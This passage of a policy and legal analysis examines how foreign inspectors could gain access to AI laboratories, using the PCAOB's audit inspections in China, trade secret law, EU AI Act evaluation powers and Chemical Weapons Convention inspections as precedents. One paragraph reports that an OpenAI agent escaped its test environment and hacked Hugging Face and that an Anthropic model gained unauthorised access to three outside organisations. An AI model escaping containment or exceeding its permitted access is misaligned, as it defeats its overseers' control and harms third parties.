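The simplest request is to test the public model by typing questions, because Chinese companies already offer foreigners this access. China is not known to have cut off foreign users of a model, as the US government did in June 2026, though Article 12 of the Export Control Law might give it a basis for trying.

### How the two systems compare

The Chinese laws are vaguer than the American ones. An American exporter can read the Commerce Control List and the definition of a release, and use them to argue a case. In China, the list of secrets may itself be secret, and "national security or interests" has no clear limit. But the United States looks less predictable after the Fable 5 order, which contradicted BIS's published advice.

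Courts offer a Chinese laboratory very little protection. Cory argues that China has no independent judiciary able to review the state's access to data, and that the laws bind companies while leaving officials maximum discretion. His testimony made the case for American digital trade policy, and much of his evidence concerns the state's power to obtain data rather than its power to withhold it. He is right about discretion, because the statute makes a decision in a data security review final. American companies have few ways to challenge an export decision, but Legion LegalTech could at least file a complaint.

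The same discretion would make it easier for China's leaders to allow an inspection they wanted. Officials can approve exceptions to nearly every Chinese restriction here, and they could give much of that approval without new legislation. In the United States, Congress might have to act before inspectors could see nuclear weapons information or before a treaty could override other federal law.

Approval would still be slow if the laboratory had to get it from each agency separately. The Commerce Ministry has 45 working days to decide on a dual-use licence, and the Cyberspace Administration has about as long for a data assessment. The secrecy and state security authorities are independent of both, and a permit from one agency might not protect an engineer from another. The laboratory's lawyers would therefore want a written decision from high enough in the government to bind them all. That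 could also take a long time, as American audit inspectors waited many years before Beijing agreed to let them in.

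## How did China come to admit US audit inspectors?

A company that sells shares on an American stock exchange must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. Since 2002 a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has had a legal duty to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, question the staff and read the work papers, the auditors' records of what they checked and found. The PCAOB does this in more than 50 jurisdictions. China refused to allow full inspections until 2022, largely on the grounds that work papers might contain state secrets. This is the closest case there is to foreign inspectors getting past Chinese secrecy law.

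### Thirteen years of refusal

In October 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules on foreign inspections of Chinese companies listed abroad and their auditors. A foreign regulator needed Chinese approval for an on-site inspection, and then had to either let Chinese officials lead it or rely on the results of a Chinese inspection (Lee 2022, *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*).

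Foreign regulators who wanted only documents faced a different obstacle, which was screening before release. The National Law Review describes a procedure in which the accounting firm removed state secrets and other sensitive information, then hired an independent law firm to certify the screening. The CSRC reviewed what was left and passed it to the foreign regulator.

Accounting firms in China could therefore break American law by withholding papers or Chinese law by handing them over. Deloitte's Chinese affiliate refused a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets and oversees the PCAOB. In 2014 an SEC judge barred the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks from auditing US-listed companies for six months, because they had withheld papers. The ban never took effect because the firms appealed, and in 2015 they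 settled for $500,000 each.

The regulators also tried to cooperate. *柳暗花明* (2022), a commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, records that a PCAOB delegation watched a Chinese inspection of a large accounting firm in 2012. In 2013 the two sides signed a memorandum on sharing work papers that contained no state secrets, but it covered only enforcement cases, not inspections. In 2016 they agreed on a trial inspection of one firm, but the PCAOB could not complete it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others.

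China then put its position into statute. Article 177 of the Securities Law, in force since March 2020, allows the CSRC to set up cooperation with foreign regulators but forbids those regulators to investigate or collect evidence "directly" in mainland China. It also forbids anyone to give foreigners documents about securities business without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant departments. The SEC's *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers* warns investors about the article.

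The PCAOB did not accept that such laws made inspection impossible. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the board's December 2021 report, according to which Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing papers first and on a cooperation agreement. Other countries had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had dealt with them through agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The CSRC objected in a statement on the website of China's State Council that the report did not fully or objectively reflect China's efforts. It had sent the PCAOB a fourth proposal for joint inspections in August 2020. The two sides' accounts of the talks are hard to check, but the failed trial of 2016 suggests that a joint inspection would have been of little use while Chinese officials could still remove pages.

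### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became US law on 18 December 2020. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors in that country. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those auditors. If the SEC identifies a company for three consecutive years, its shares can no longer be traded in the United States.

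The penalty therefore fell on the auditors' clients, which had far more money at stake than the auditors. The PCAOB made its first adverse findings on mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so a trading ban could have started in 2024. By 13 December 2022 the SEC had identified 172 companies at risk of a ban, including Alibaba, JD.com and Baidu, according to Quartz.

YJ Fischer, who ran the SEC's international office, warned in May 2022 that time was running out. *China-Based Companies* (2022), a lawyers' blog post on her speech, reports that she called claims of national security material in audit work papers "questionable at best". She also suggested that China could take its most sensitive companies off American exchanges. That August, five of China's largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.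 Lee took this as a likely signal that Beijing would put data security ahead of the benefits of an American listing. The departures may also have made an agreement easier, because China would have fewer sensitive files to show inspectors. The two governments signed an agreement two weeks after the companies' announcement.

American officials credited Congress. In *Statement On PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms In China*, SEC commissioner Lizárraga (2022) complained that access had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". The CSRC attributed the access to mutual respect, professionalism and pragmatism. The timing supports the American account. The same regulators had signed agreements in 2013 and 2016 that did not open the work papers, but they succeeded within two years of the Act. The CSRC began to help with PCAOB document requests in April 2022, a month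 after the SEC started naming companies and four months before the 2022 agreement.

### What the two sides agreed

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed the Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. Two further agreements, on inspections and on investigations, accompany it, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. The parties have not published the text. Outsiders know it from each side's description, and the descriptions differ:

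| Question | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the firms and audits? | The PCAOB alone, without consulting Chinese officials | The two sides coordinate their plans in advance |
| How do inspectors get the papers? | They see complete papers with nothing blacked out | The Chinese side obtains the papers and transfers them |
| Who interviews the staff? | The PCAOB, with direct access to everyone involved | The PCAOB, with Chinese officials taking part and assisting |
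| What happens to personal data? | Inspectors may view it under a special procedure and keep what they need | The Chinese side treats it separately, under agreed procedures |
| Who may face consequences? | The SEC may use the information for any of its purposes | Oversight applies to audit firms, not the companies they audit |

Both accounts of the choice of audits can be true. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the first inspections, the PCAOB waited until after the signing to tell the firms and the Chinese authorities which audits it had selected, and then told them so that they could make arrangements. Chinese officials therefore could not choose the audits, but they had time to prepare, because the inspectors started work on 19 September, more than three weeks after the signing. The risk of tampering is modest with work papers, because auditors have to finalise their files soon after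 an audit. An AI laboratory with three weeks' notice might be able to rewrite its training logs, unless it had already deposited an encrypted copy elsewhere.

Having the CSRC transfer the papers helps to reconcile the inspections with Article 177. The CSRC can consent to the disclosure by handing over the papers itself, and Chinese lawyers can argue that the Americans are not collecting evidence "directly". Chinese officials may still read everything first, as they had always wanted to, but they gave up the right to remove things.

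Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* reports that PCAOB investigators may question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts, but Chinese officials take part. An accountant is likely to speak less freely in front of an official whose government can prosecute her for revealing a secret. But if the official hears her answer and doesn't object, a later prosecution may be less likely. Engineers at a Chinese AI laboratory would face the same risk, and some might prefer to have an official present.

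Personal information is "restricted data", which inspectors normally view without copying. Lee reports that the PCAOB may still keep such data when it needs them to support its findings, and may pass them to the SEC. After the first inspections, the CSRC said it had given personal data "proper treatment", while the PCAOB said nobody had withheld or redacted anything. Both statements can be true only if "proper treatment" meant the viewing procedure and did not include deleting names.

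The SEC may use what it receives to bring enforcement cases. Lee points out that it could in theory bring cases against the listed companies, despite the CSRC's view that only audit firms are subject to audit oversight. On the American account, China thus accepted that inspectors could pass evidence to a foreign enforcement agency. An AI agreement might not need to allow this if inspectors only reported whether a government was keeping its promises.

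The CSRC also describes the agreement as reciprocal, so Chinese regulators may inspect auditors in the United States. This is a small concession by the United States, because hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. It described the inspection team as more than twice the usual size, and the team stayed about three weeks longer than usual. The staff inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and took testimony in separate investigations.

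The inspectors examined eight audits, five of them from the original list. The PCAOB added two more, one at each firm, on which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. It added the eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. The PCAOB deliberately chose audits of the kinds China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

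The inspectors read thousands of pages. They also tested their right to keep documents by asking for two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 adverse findings.

The PCAOB had some incentive to find its access adequate, because it was judging that access itself and another adverse finding would have brought well over a hundred companies closer to a trading ban. But its inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning that the auditor had signed off on the accounts without enough evidence. The PCAOB had said earlier that the findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries. The number of serious deficiencies suggests that Chinese officials either had not cleaned up the files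 beforehand or had done it badly.

Inspections have continued since. In March 2024 the PCAOB penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm, according to a headline in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The same article reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October 2026. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. It was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. Access is still not secure after four years. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time of the visit.

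### Which Chinese rules changed

Chinese officials gave the inspectors access to the audit papers without waiting for new legislation, and the inspectors had finished in Hong Kong before China replaced its 2009 rules. Working in Hong Kong also avoided Article 177's ban on direct investigation, which applies only in the mainland. The papers still had to cross the border, and the South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

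In February 2023 the CSRC, the Ministry of Finance and the national secrecy and archives administrations issued new confidentiality provisions for companies listing overseas. The provisions took effect on 31 March and dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections or that foreign regulators rely on Chinese results. Foreign regulators must instead work through a cooperation mechanism, in which the CSRC and other Chinese authorities provide the necessary assistance.

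The new provisions kept much of the old system. Work papers produced in mainland China must stay there unless officials approve their transfer. An auditor or listed company needs consent before it cooperates with a foreign inspection. To give anyone documents that contain state secrets or the work secrets of state bodies, a company needs approval from the responsible department and must notify the secrecy authorities.

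China also tried to keep secrets from entering the work papers. Lee notes that the draft provisions, published in April 2022, omitted an older clause on how to store work papers containing state secrets. He suggests the omission might reflect official thinking about what auditors should put in future work papers. In August 2022 a CSRC official said that work papers generally contain no state secrets, personal privacy or large amounts of user data, which was close to what Fischer had argued in May. An AI laboratory could similarly keep sensitive material out of the records it prepares for inspectors, but only if the two governments agreed on the contents of those records before training began.

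American inspectors can work in Shanghai because Chinese officials consent, and the officials could withdraw that consent without amending any law. Article 177 did not change. Legislators also created no exception for audit inspectors in the State Secrets Law, which they widened in 2024, or in the Data Security Law, which still requires approval for disclosure to foreign law enforcement.

### Checks on American goods in China

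The United States has a weaker arrangement for checking what happens to American goods in China. In an end-use check, a BIS official visits a buyer to confirm that an item is at the location listed in the export papers and that the buyer is using it as declared. Under the 2004 understanding, officials from China's Commerce Ministry arrange and attend the visits, and BIS cannot enter a company's premises without the ministry's agreement.

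For years the ministry could delay checks with few consequences. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days it would begin moving the company to the stricter Entity List. The ministry soon arranged a batch of overdue checks, and in December BIS took more than 20 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. As with the audits, Chinese officials cooperated more once refusing had automatic consequences for Chinese companies.

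These visits resemble the simplest form of AI inspection, in which someone counts the chips in a data centre. A BIS official can compare the chips in a room with the exporter's records. But she visits the declared buyer, and a company that obtained smuggled chips does not appear in those records. BIS has no reason to count chips that China made without American technology, although an AI agreement would have to cover them. The official also learns little about what the chips computed, because she has no right to read the owner's code or training logs.

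### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Audit work papers are much less sensitive than most of what an AI inspector might ask for. They mainly show how an auditor checked last year's accounts, and they lose value with time. Lee warns that the papers of large state-owned companies in strategic sectors might indirectly reveal national plans. Even so, a copy of audit papers only gives a PCAOB inspector information about a company, while a copy of a model's weights would give an AI inspector the model itself. China might accept the 2022 terms for chip records and some training logs. For weights, the two sides would at least have to drop the inspectors' right to keep copies.

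The procedure for restricted data may be the more useful model for AI inspections. Inspectors could read user conversations or parts of the training code at the laboratory, with an official present, and take away only their conclusions. But the PCAOB insisted on the right to keep whatever supported its findings, because otherwise it could not have proved them to anyone else. AI inspectors who accused a government of cheating would also need to keep their evidence to prove it.

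The threat of delisting also gave the United States unusual leverage, because American officials could by law withdraw Chinese companies' access to American stock exchanges without China's agreement. Governments might use AI chips or access to their markets in the same way. However, BIS already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold, and a laboratory that works mainly for its own government may not need foreign customers. Such leverage would also not open American laboratories to Chinese inspectors. The United States gave up almost nothing in the audit dispute, whereas a reciprocal AI agreement would require it to waive some of its own secrecy and export rules.

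Chinese companies could also avoid audit inspections by leaving the American market, as the five state-owned companies did. The PCAOB could tolerate that because its job is to protect people who invest in the United States, who no longer needed protection from companies that had left. An AI agreement could not let the most sensitive laboratories opt out, since they are the most likely to be training the models it restricts.

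China could still withdraw its consent. The SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, stressed in a statement published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the PCAOB would judge its access again every year, and that the 2022 decision had only reset the three-year clock. Two weeks later Congress shortened the period to two years. A two-year delay is tolerable for audits, because firms must keep their papers and inspectors can read the old ones when they return, but an AI laboratory could complete several large training runs in that time.

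## Can trade secret law keep inspectors out?

A company can reveal its own trade secrets to anyone, so trade secret law is a weak barrier if a laboratory wants to cooperate. The law matters more if the laboratory refuses, or if its files contain someone else's secrets. Even a willing laboratory would want to know whether its information stays legally secret after the visit, and who pays if an inspector leaks it.

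### Whose permission is enough?

Closed model weights and training code would normally be trade secrets under American law, and so might the number of chips used in a training run. Revealing a trade secret is generally unlawful only without the owner's consent, so a laboratory can show an inspector its own code without breaking trade secret law.

A trade secret can be disclosed without its owner's consent if the law requires it. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive treats a disclosure as lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. An inspection agreement the EU had joined would count as EU law, but an order from an American or Chinese regulator would not.

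However, a laboratory rarely owns everything in its files, which may include a chip maker's technical notes, a cloud company's network plans and data licensed from a publisher. Contracts with these owners often allow disclosures that the law requires but not voluntary ones, so a laboratory could breach its contracts by joining a voluntary trial inspection. Governments could avoid this by making inspections compulsory even for laboratories that welcome them.

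An employee who acts without the company's permission takes a much greater risk. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to copy, send or communicate a trade secret "without authorization" while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Economic espionage*, 2021). The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the employee wanted to harm the company. The penalty can reach 15 years in prison.

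An engineer questioned during a foreign government's inspection knows that her answers will benefit that government, so her defence would depend on having the laboratory's permission. If the laboratory had authorised her to discuss only chip-hours and she also explained the training method, she might have committed a crime. Laboratories would need to tell staff in writing what they may discuss, and inspectors would need to accept that an engineer may refuse to discuss anything else.

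Whistleblowers have a similar problem, because American law gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes in confidence to American officials or to a lawyer, but doesn't mention foreign officials. The EU's AI Office has a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An engineer in San Francisco who used the tool to send her employer's training records to Brussels could face prosecution in the United States. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would have to extend the American immunity to cover reports to the inspectorate.

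### Does the secret survive the visit?

Thousands of people can know a trade secret without ending its legal protection, as long as each has a duty to keep it. A company that reveals the secret to people with no such duty can lose its rights. A laboratory would therefore want every inspector to accept a duty of confidentiality before the visit. It could also mark the files as confidential, provide a reading room where nobody can make copies, and record what each inspector opens. The law requires reasonable measures to protect the secret, but they don't have to be perfect.

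A foreign official's promise of secrecy is harder to enforce than an employee's, because foreign governments are usually immune from lawsuits and treaties often give inspectors immunity too. A competitor that obtained a leaked file might argue that the laboratory had been careless to show the file to a rival state. That argument would be weak if the law had required the disclosure, but stronger if the laboratory had volunteered it.

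Governments can agree in advance that showing trade secrets to inspectors does not end their legal protection. Under a footnote in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), giving source code to a regulator does not harm the code's status as a trade secret. An AI agreement could include a similar provision for code, weights and records. This would preserve the laboratory's right to sue, but that right would be of little use if someone posted the weights online, because no court could make them secret again.

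### Who pays for a leak?

The main American law against leaks by officials is 18 U.S.C. § 1905. Its text, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, forbids federal officers and employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work to any extent "not authorized by law". An offender can go to prison for a year and loses the job. The defendant must be an officer or employee of the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors. The law would therefore not apply to a Chinese inspector or, normally, to the staff of an international agency, but an American official escorting them would need legal authority before explaining a laboratory's secrets to them.

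The company might also claim compensation from the US government. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data, which it said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. The EPA could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this took its property, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay.

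The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property in this sense, but the answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could Monsanto claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise |
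| After September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use and publish some data | No, if the EPA kept to those terms |

The Court also refused to block the EPA from using the data. If the government takes property for a public purpose, the owner can normally sue for money afterwards but cannot stop the taking. A laboratory that objected to an inspection on these grounds would therefore probably have to let the inspectors in and claim compensation later.

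*Monsanto* suggests that the government would owe laboratories nothing for using their trade secrets if Congress told laboratories in advance what inspectors would see and how the government would use it. A laboratory would have a stronger claim to compensation if the information leaked, since that would break the promised terms, or if it had trained the model before Congress passed the law.

Later decisions make the government's position less secure. Monsanto had accepted the conditions in return for permission to sell pesticides, a dangerous product. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers, because selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government grants. A laboratory would argue that training a model is more like selling raisins, and the government would answer that a frontier model is more like a pesticide. The government's argument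 is more convincing if the agreement exists because the models are dangerous.

It is also unclear whether the United States would have to pay if a foreign inspector leaked the file. The government could argue that another country did the damage, while the laboratory could argue that the government had forced it to take the risk. When Congress legislated for chemical weapons inspections, it provided for compensation in the statute. The sums could be much larger for AI, since a leading model may be worth billions of dollars. The EU's treaties, by comparison, require it to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties.

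### China's new provisions

China's market regulator issued new trade secret provisions in February 2026 that took effect on 1 June. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), the technical information they protect includes data, algorithms, computer programs and code. Records of failed experiments can also qualify, and training logs contain many of them. China's Supreme People's Court had already listed data and algorithms in its 2020 rules for civil cases, although Cheng (2026), in *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect*, wrote in the state-run China Daily that the new provisions explicitly protect both for the first time.

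An inspector could come under these provisions, which require people who learn a secret through inspection or certification to keep it confidential if the owner asks. The wording is broad enough to cover a visit to a laboratory, though the drafters probably had product testing in mind. The provisions also list measures that count as protecting a secret, including rules for visitors, different levels of access, masked data and activity logs. A Chinese laboratory that used these measures during an inspection could more easily show afterwards that its code was still secret.

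A person generally doesn't infringe a trade secret by lawfully disclosing it to "state organs" to protect national security or the public interest. That phrase almost certainly refers to Chinese bodies, so an employee could not rely on this exception when talking to a foreign inspectorate. Market regulators must keep confidential the trade secrets they learn in their own investigations, but this duty doesn't extend to foreign officials.

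The fines run from 100,000 yuan to 5 million yuan, with the highest range for serious cases such as those that endanger national interests. According to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026), the rules also apply to infringements abroad that harm Chinese businesses. A foreign inspector who sold a laboratory's code after going home might face a Chinese penalty, though China would struggle to collect it unless the inspector had property there.

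China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026), a specialist's analysis, warns against overstating the provisions' importance. They are a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes and cannot widen them. Chinese and foreign companies have also rarely used this kind of enforcement. The Criminal Law is a greater danger to laboratory staff. Since 2021 it has been a crime under that law to illegally provide trade secrets to any foreign institution, organisation or person, punishable by more than five years in prison in serious cases. This offence would clearly cover disclosures to an international inspectorate, whereas the American offence requires a benefit to a foreign government or a body or agent connected with one.

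### Source code in trade agreements

Technology companies have long worried that governments would demand their source code as a condition of entering a market. Several trade agreements therefore forbid such demands, including the USMCA (Article 19.16) and the CPTPP (Article 14.17), a pact among mostly Pacific countries that Britain joined in 2024.

| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 |
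|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Source code |
| When the ban applies | When access is a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software | The same |
| Which software | Any software owned by someone from another member country | Only mass-market software, and not if it is used for critical infrastructure |
| Exception for regulators | Yes, for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding, with safeguards against leaks | No general exception for inspections, though a government may require changes to code so that it complies with the law |

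The USMCA would let a Canadian regulator demand an American laboratory's code for a particular inspection, but not demand code routinely from everyone who wants to sell software in Canada. The CPTPP has no equivalent exception for inspections, so a government would have to argue that the software fell outside the agreement's article on source code or rely on wider exceptions, such as the one for security.

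Both articles may matter less for AI than they appear to. Neither mentions model weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. Both cover the code of software that is sold, whereas a laboratory keeps its training code and sells access to the resulting model. A government could argue that it may demand the weights and the training code, although a company would probably reply that the articles are meant to protect this kind of secret.

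These articles would not obstruct an inspection between the United States and China in any case, because neither country belongs to the CPTPP and China is outside the USMCA. In 2019 the United States made Japan a promise much like the one in the USMCA, but in 2023 it stopped supporting a similar rule at the World Trade Organization, to leave room for regulating technology companies.

The Phase One trade deal, which the United States and China signed in 2020, is more useful to inspectors. Article 1.9 requires both countries to prohibit officials and outside experts from making unauthorized disclosures of trade secrets that companies submit in legal or regulatory proceedings. It also requires China to stop its agencies from requesting more information than they need. An AI agreement could adapt these terms, although they were not written for treaty inspections.

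### What Brussels can demand from American laboratories

The European Union already has powers over foreign AI developers that an international inspectorate would want. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that these powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. But models that were on the market before August 2025 come under full enforcement only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

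The Commission usually starts by requesting documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

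The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes this much more specific. The Commission may ask for model weights, the computers that host the model, and any level of access the company gives its own employees. It may also require the company to switch off logs that could track the evaluators, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. The company would then have no record of what the evaluators had opened, which would make a leak harder to trace.

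The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the broad access powers in the draft regulation but pointed out that the Act itself names only interfaces and source code. A company might therefore challenge a demand for weights by arguing that the Commission had expanded its powers without new legislation. The Commission has the better argument, because the Act mentions source code only as an example of appropriate means.

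*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires evaluators to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must protect and delete once they no longer need them. But the Commission may share confidential information, which could include an American laboratory's secrets, with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

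The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that intentionally or negligently refuses information or access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

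These powers don't amount to a full inspection regime. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention building searches or compulsory interviews, and they give the Commission no right to count all of a company's chips. The powers would help the Commission learn what a model can do, but not whether the company had secretly trained another one.

### The first requests

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce serious risks. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the subjects were cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

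In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies then came under closer scrutiny. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

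*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has not publicly demanded either company's weights or source code, and nobody yet knows how an American laboratory would respond if it did.

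The companies may dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. A laboratory's most capable models are often unreleased, so if the lawyers are right, the AI Office could examine a product on sale in Paris but not a stronger model that its developer uses only in California.

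### If Washington forbids what Brussels demands

American law does not generally stop a laboratory from answering the AI Office. The export control list has no entry for general-purpose weights or ordinary training code, and the US rule on bulk personal data lists no EU member. A laboratory would need more care with chip designs and defence work. It would also have to check the experts' nationalities, which matter under US export law but are not among the Commission's criteria for independence.

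The Commerce Department could create a direct conflict by sending a laboratory a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The Commission objected to that order, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). But an order that bars all foreigners from a model also removes it from the European market, so the Commission has less reason to inspect it. The conflict would be sharper if the US government let the company keep selling the model in Europe but forbade it to show European officials the weights.

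The company would probably obey American export law, because its managers could go to prison for wilfully breaking it, whereas Article 101 provides only for fines on the company. It would then argue in Europe that it had not been free to comply. Articles 92 and 101 don't list a foreign ban as an excuse, though the Commission must consider the nature and gravity of a violation when it sets a fine, and a court could reduce the fine. The Commission might prefer to keep the model off the market until it had inspected it adequately.

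American officials would find it awkward to argue that a foreign ban should always excuse a company. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. The SEC likewise rejected Chinese secrecy rules as an excuse in the audit dispute, though inspectors got the papers only after the two governments reached an agreement.

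The European Commission and the American government could settle a dispute over access to model weights in a similar way. The Commission must ask for access that suits the purpose of its evaluation, so it could accept tests through an interface if they gave it the information it needed. Otherwise, its staff could examine the weights on the laboratory's computers in California under an American licence, though the American government could revoke the licence before they finished.

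## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention get inspectors past US law?

Foreign inspectors have visited private American factories since May 2000 to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 parties that bans chemical weapons. To let them in, the US government added an exception to its export rules, and Congress passed a statute on searches, secrecy and compensation. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and come from many of its member countries. The treaty affects ordinary companies because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 guide for its clients, gives the example of solvents used in ballpoint pen ink, some of which can also be used to make mustard gas.

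### The exception in the export rules

A foreign inspector at a chemical plant may learn how to build or run controlled equipment. Under the deemed-export rule, that can count as an export to her country. Section 740.11(d) of the EAR, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, permits such exports in advance, so the company needs no individual licence. It covers controlled technology "relating to a CWC inspection site", including what foreign inspectors see there and what staff tell them. It also covers inspectors who use expertise gained in the United States at sites in other countries, which might otherwise have required a licence.

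The exception covers technology related to the inspected site, even if it has nothing to do with chemical weapons. So a company doesn't break export law if inspectors on their way to the reactor notice a controlled pump that is unrelated to such weapons. The release must still be for an official inspection, so the exception would not cover an engineer who explained the pump as a favour to an inspector's former employer.

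The exception has other limits. It doesn't cover samples that inspectors collect in the United States. It excludes military items in the EAR's "600 series", except for a group of close allies that doesn't include China. It applies only if business information stays strictly confidential. Nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, also need permission from BIS to use certain powerful computers that contain parts exported under the exception. An AI agreement might have to change that last restriction if its inspectors brought their own computers to repeat parts of a training run.

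Paragraph (a) of the same section does much less for the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Exporters may send goods and software to the agency's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo, and the agency may take them to any country for inspections as long as it keeps control of them. The paragraph does not mention technology or anything inspectors see or hear on site. A manufacturer can use it to ship a surveillance camera to Vienna, but not to explain a controlled centrifuge to an inspector. Nuclear agreements deal with such disclosures in other ways. An AI exception copied from paragraph (a) would help inspectors obtain equipment but would not let them read controlled code or interview engineers about it.

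Two other parts of the exception might apply to AI without change. Paragraph (c) covers agencies of allied governments, but an international organisation qualifies only if all its members are such governments, so one that included China would not. Paragraph (b) covers exports that support an agreement between the United States and a foreign government or international organisation. The exporter needs written authorisation from the responsible US agency and a contract with that agency to provide the items. A laboratory with such a contract might be able to show controlled technology to inspectors. However, the drafters seem to have had shipments in mind, and other EAR restrictions could still exclude Chinese recipients.

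### Getting through the factory gate

BIS can write an export exception by itself, but it cannot authorise foreigners to enter a private factory against the owner's wishes. The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that even routine workplace safety inspections need a warrant if the owner objects. So when the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the chemical weapons treaty, it required the president to certify that officials would obtain warrants. Congress set out the procedure in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

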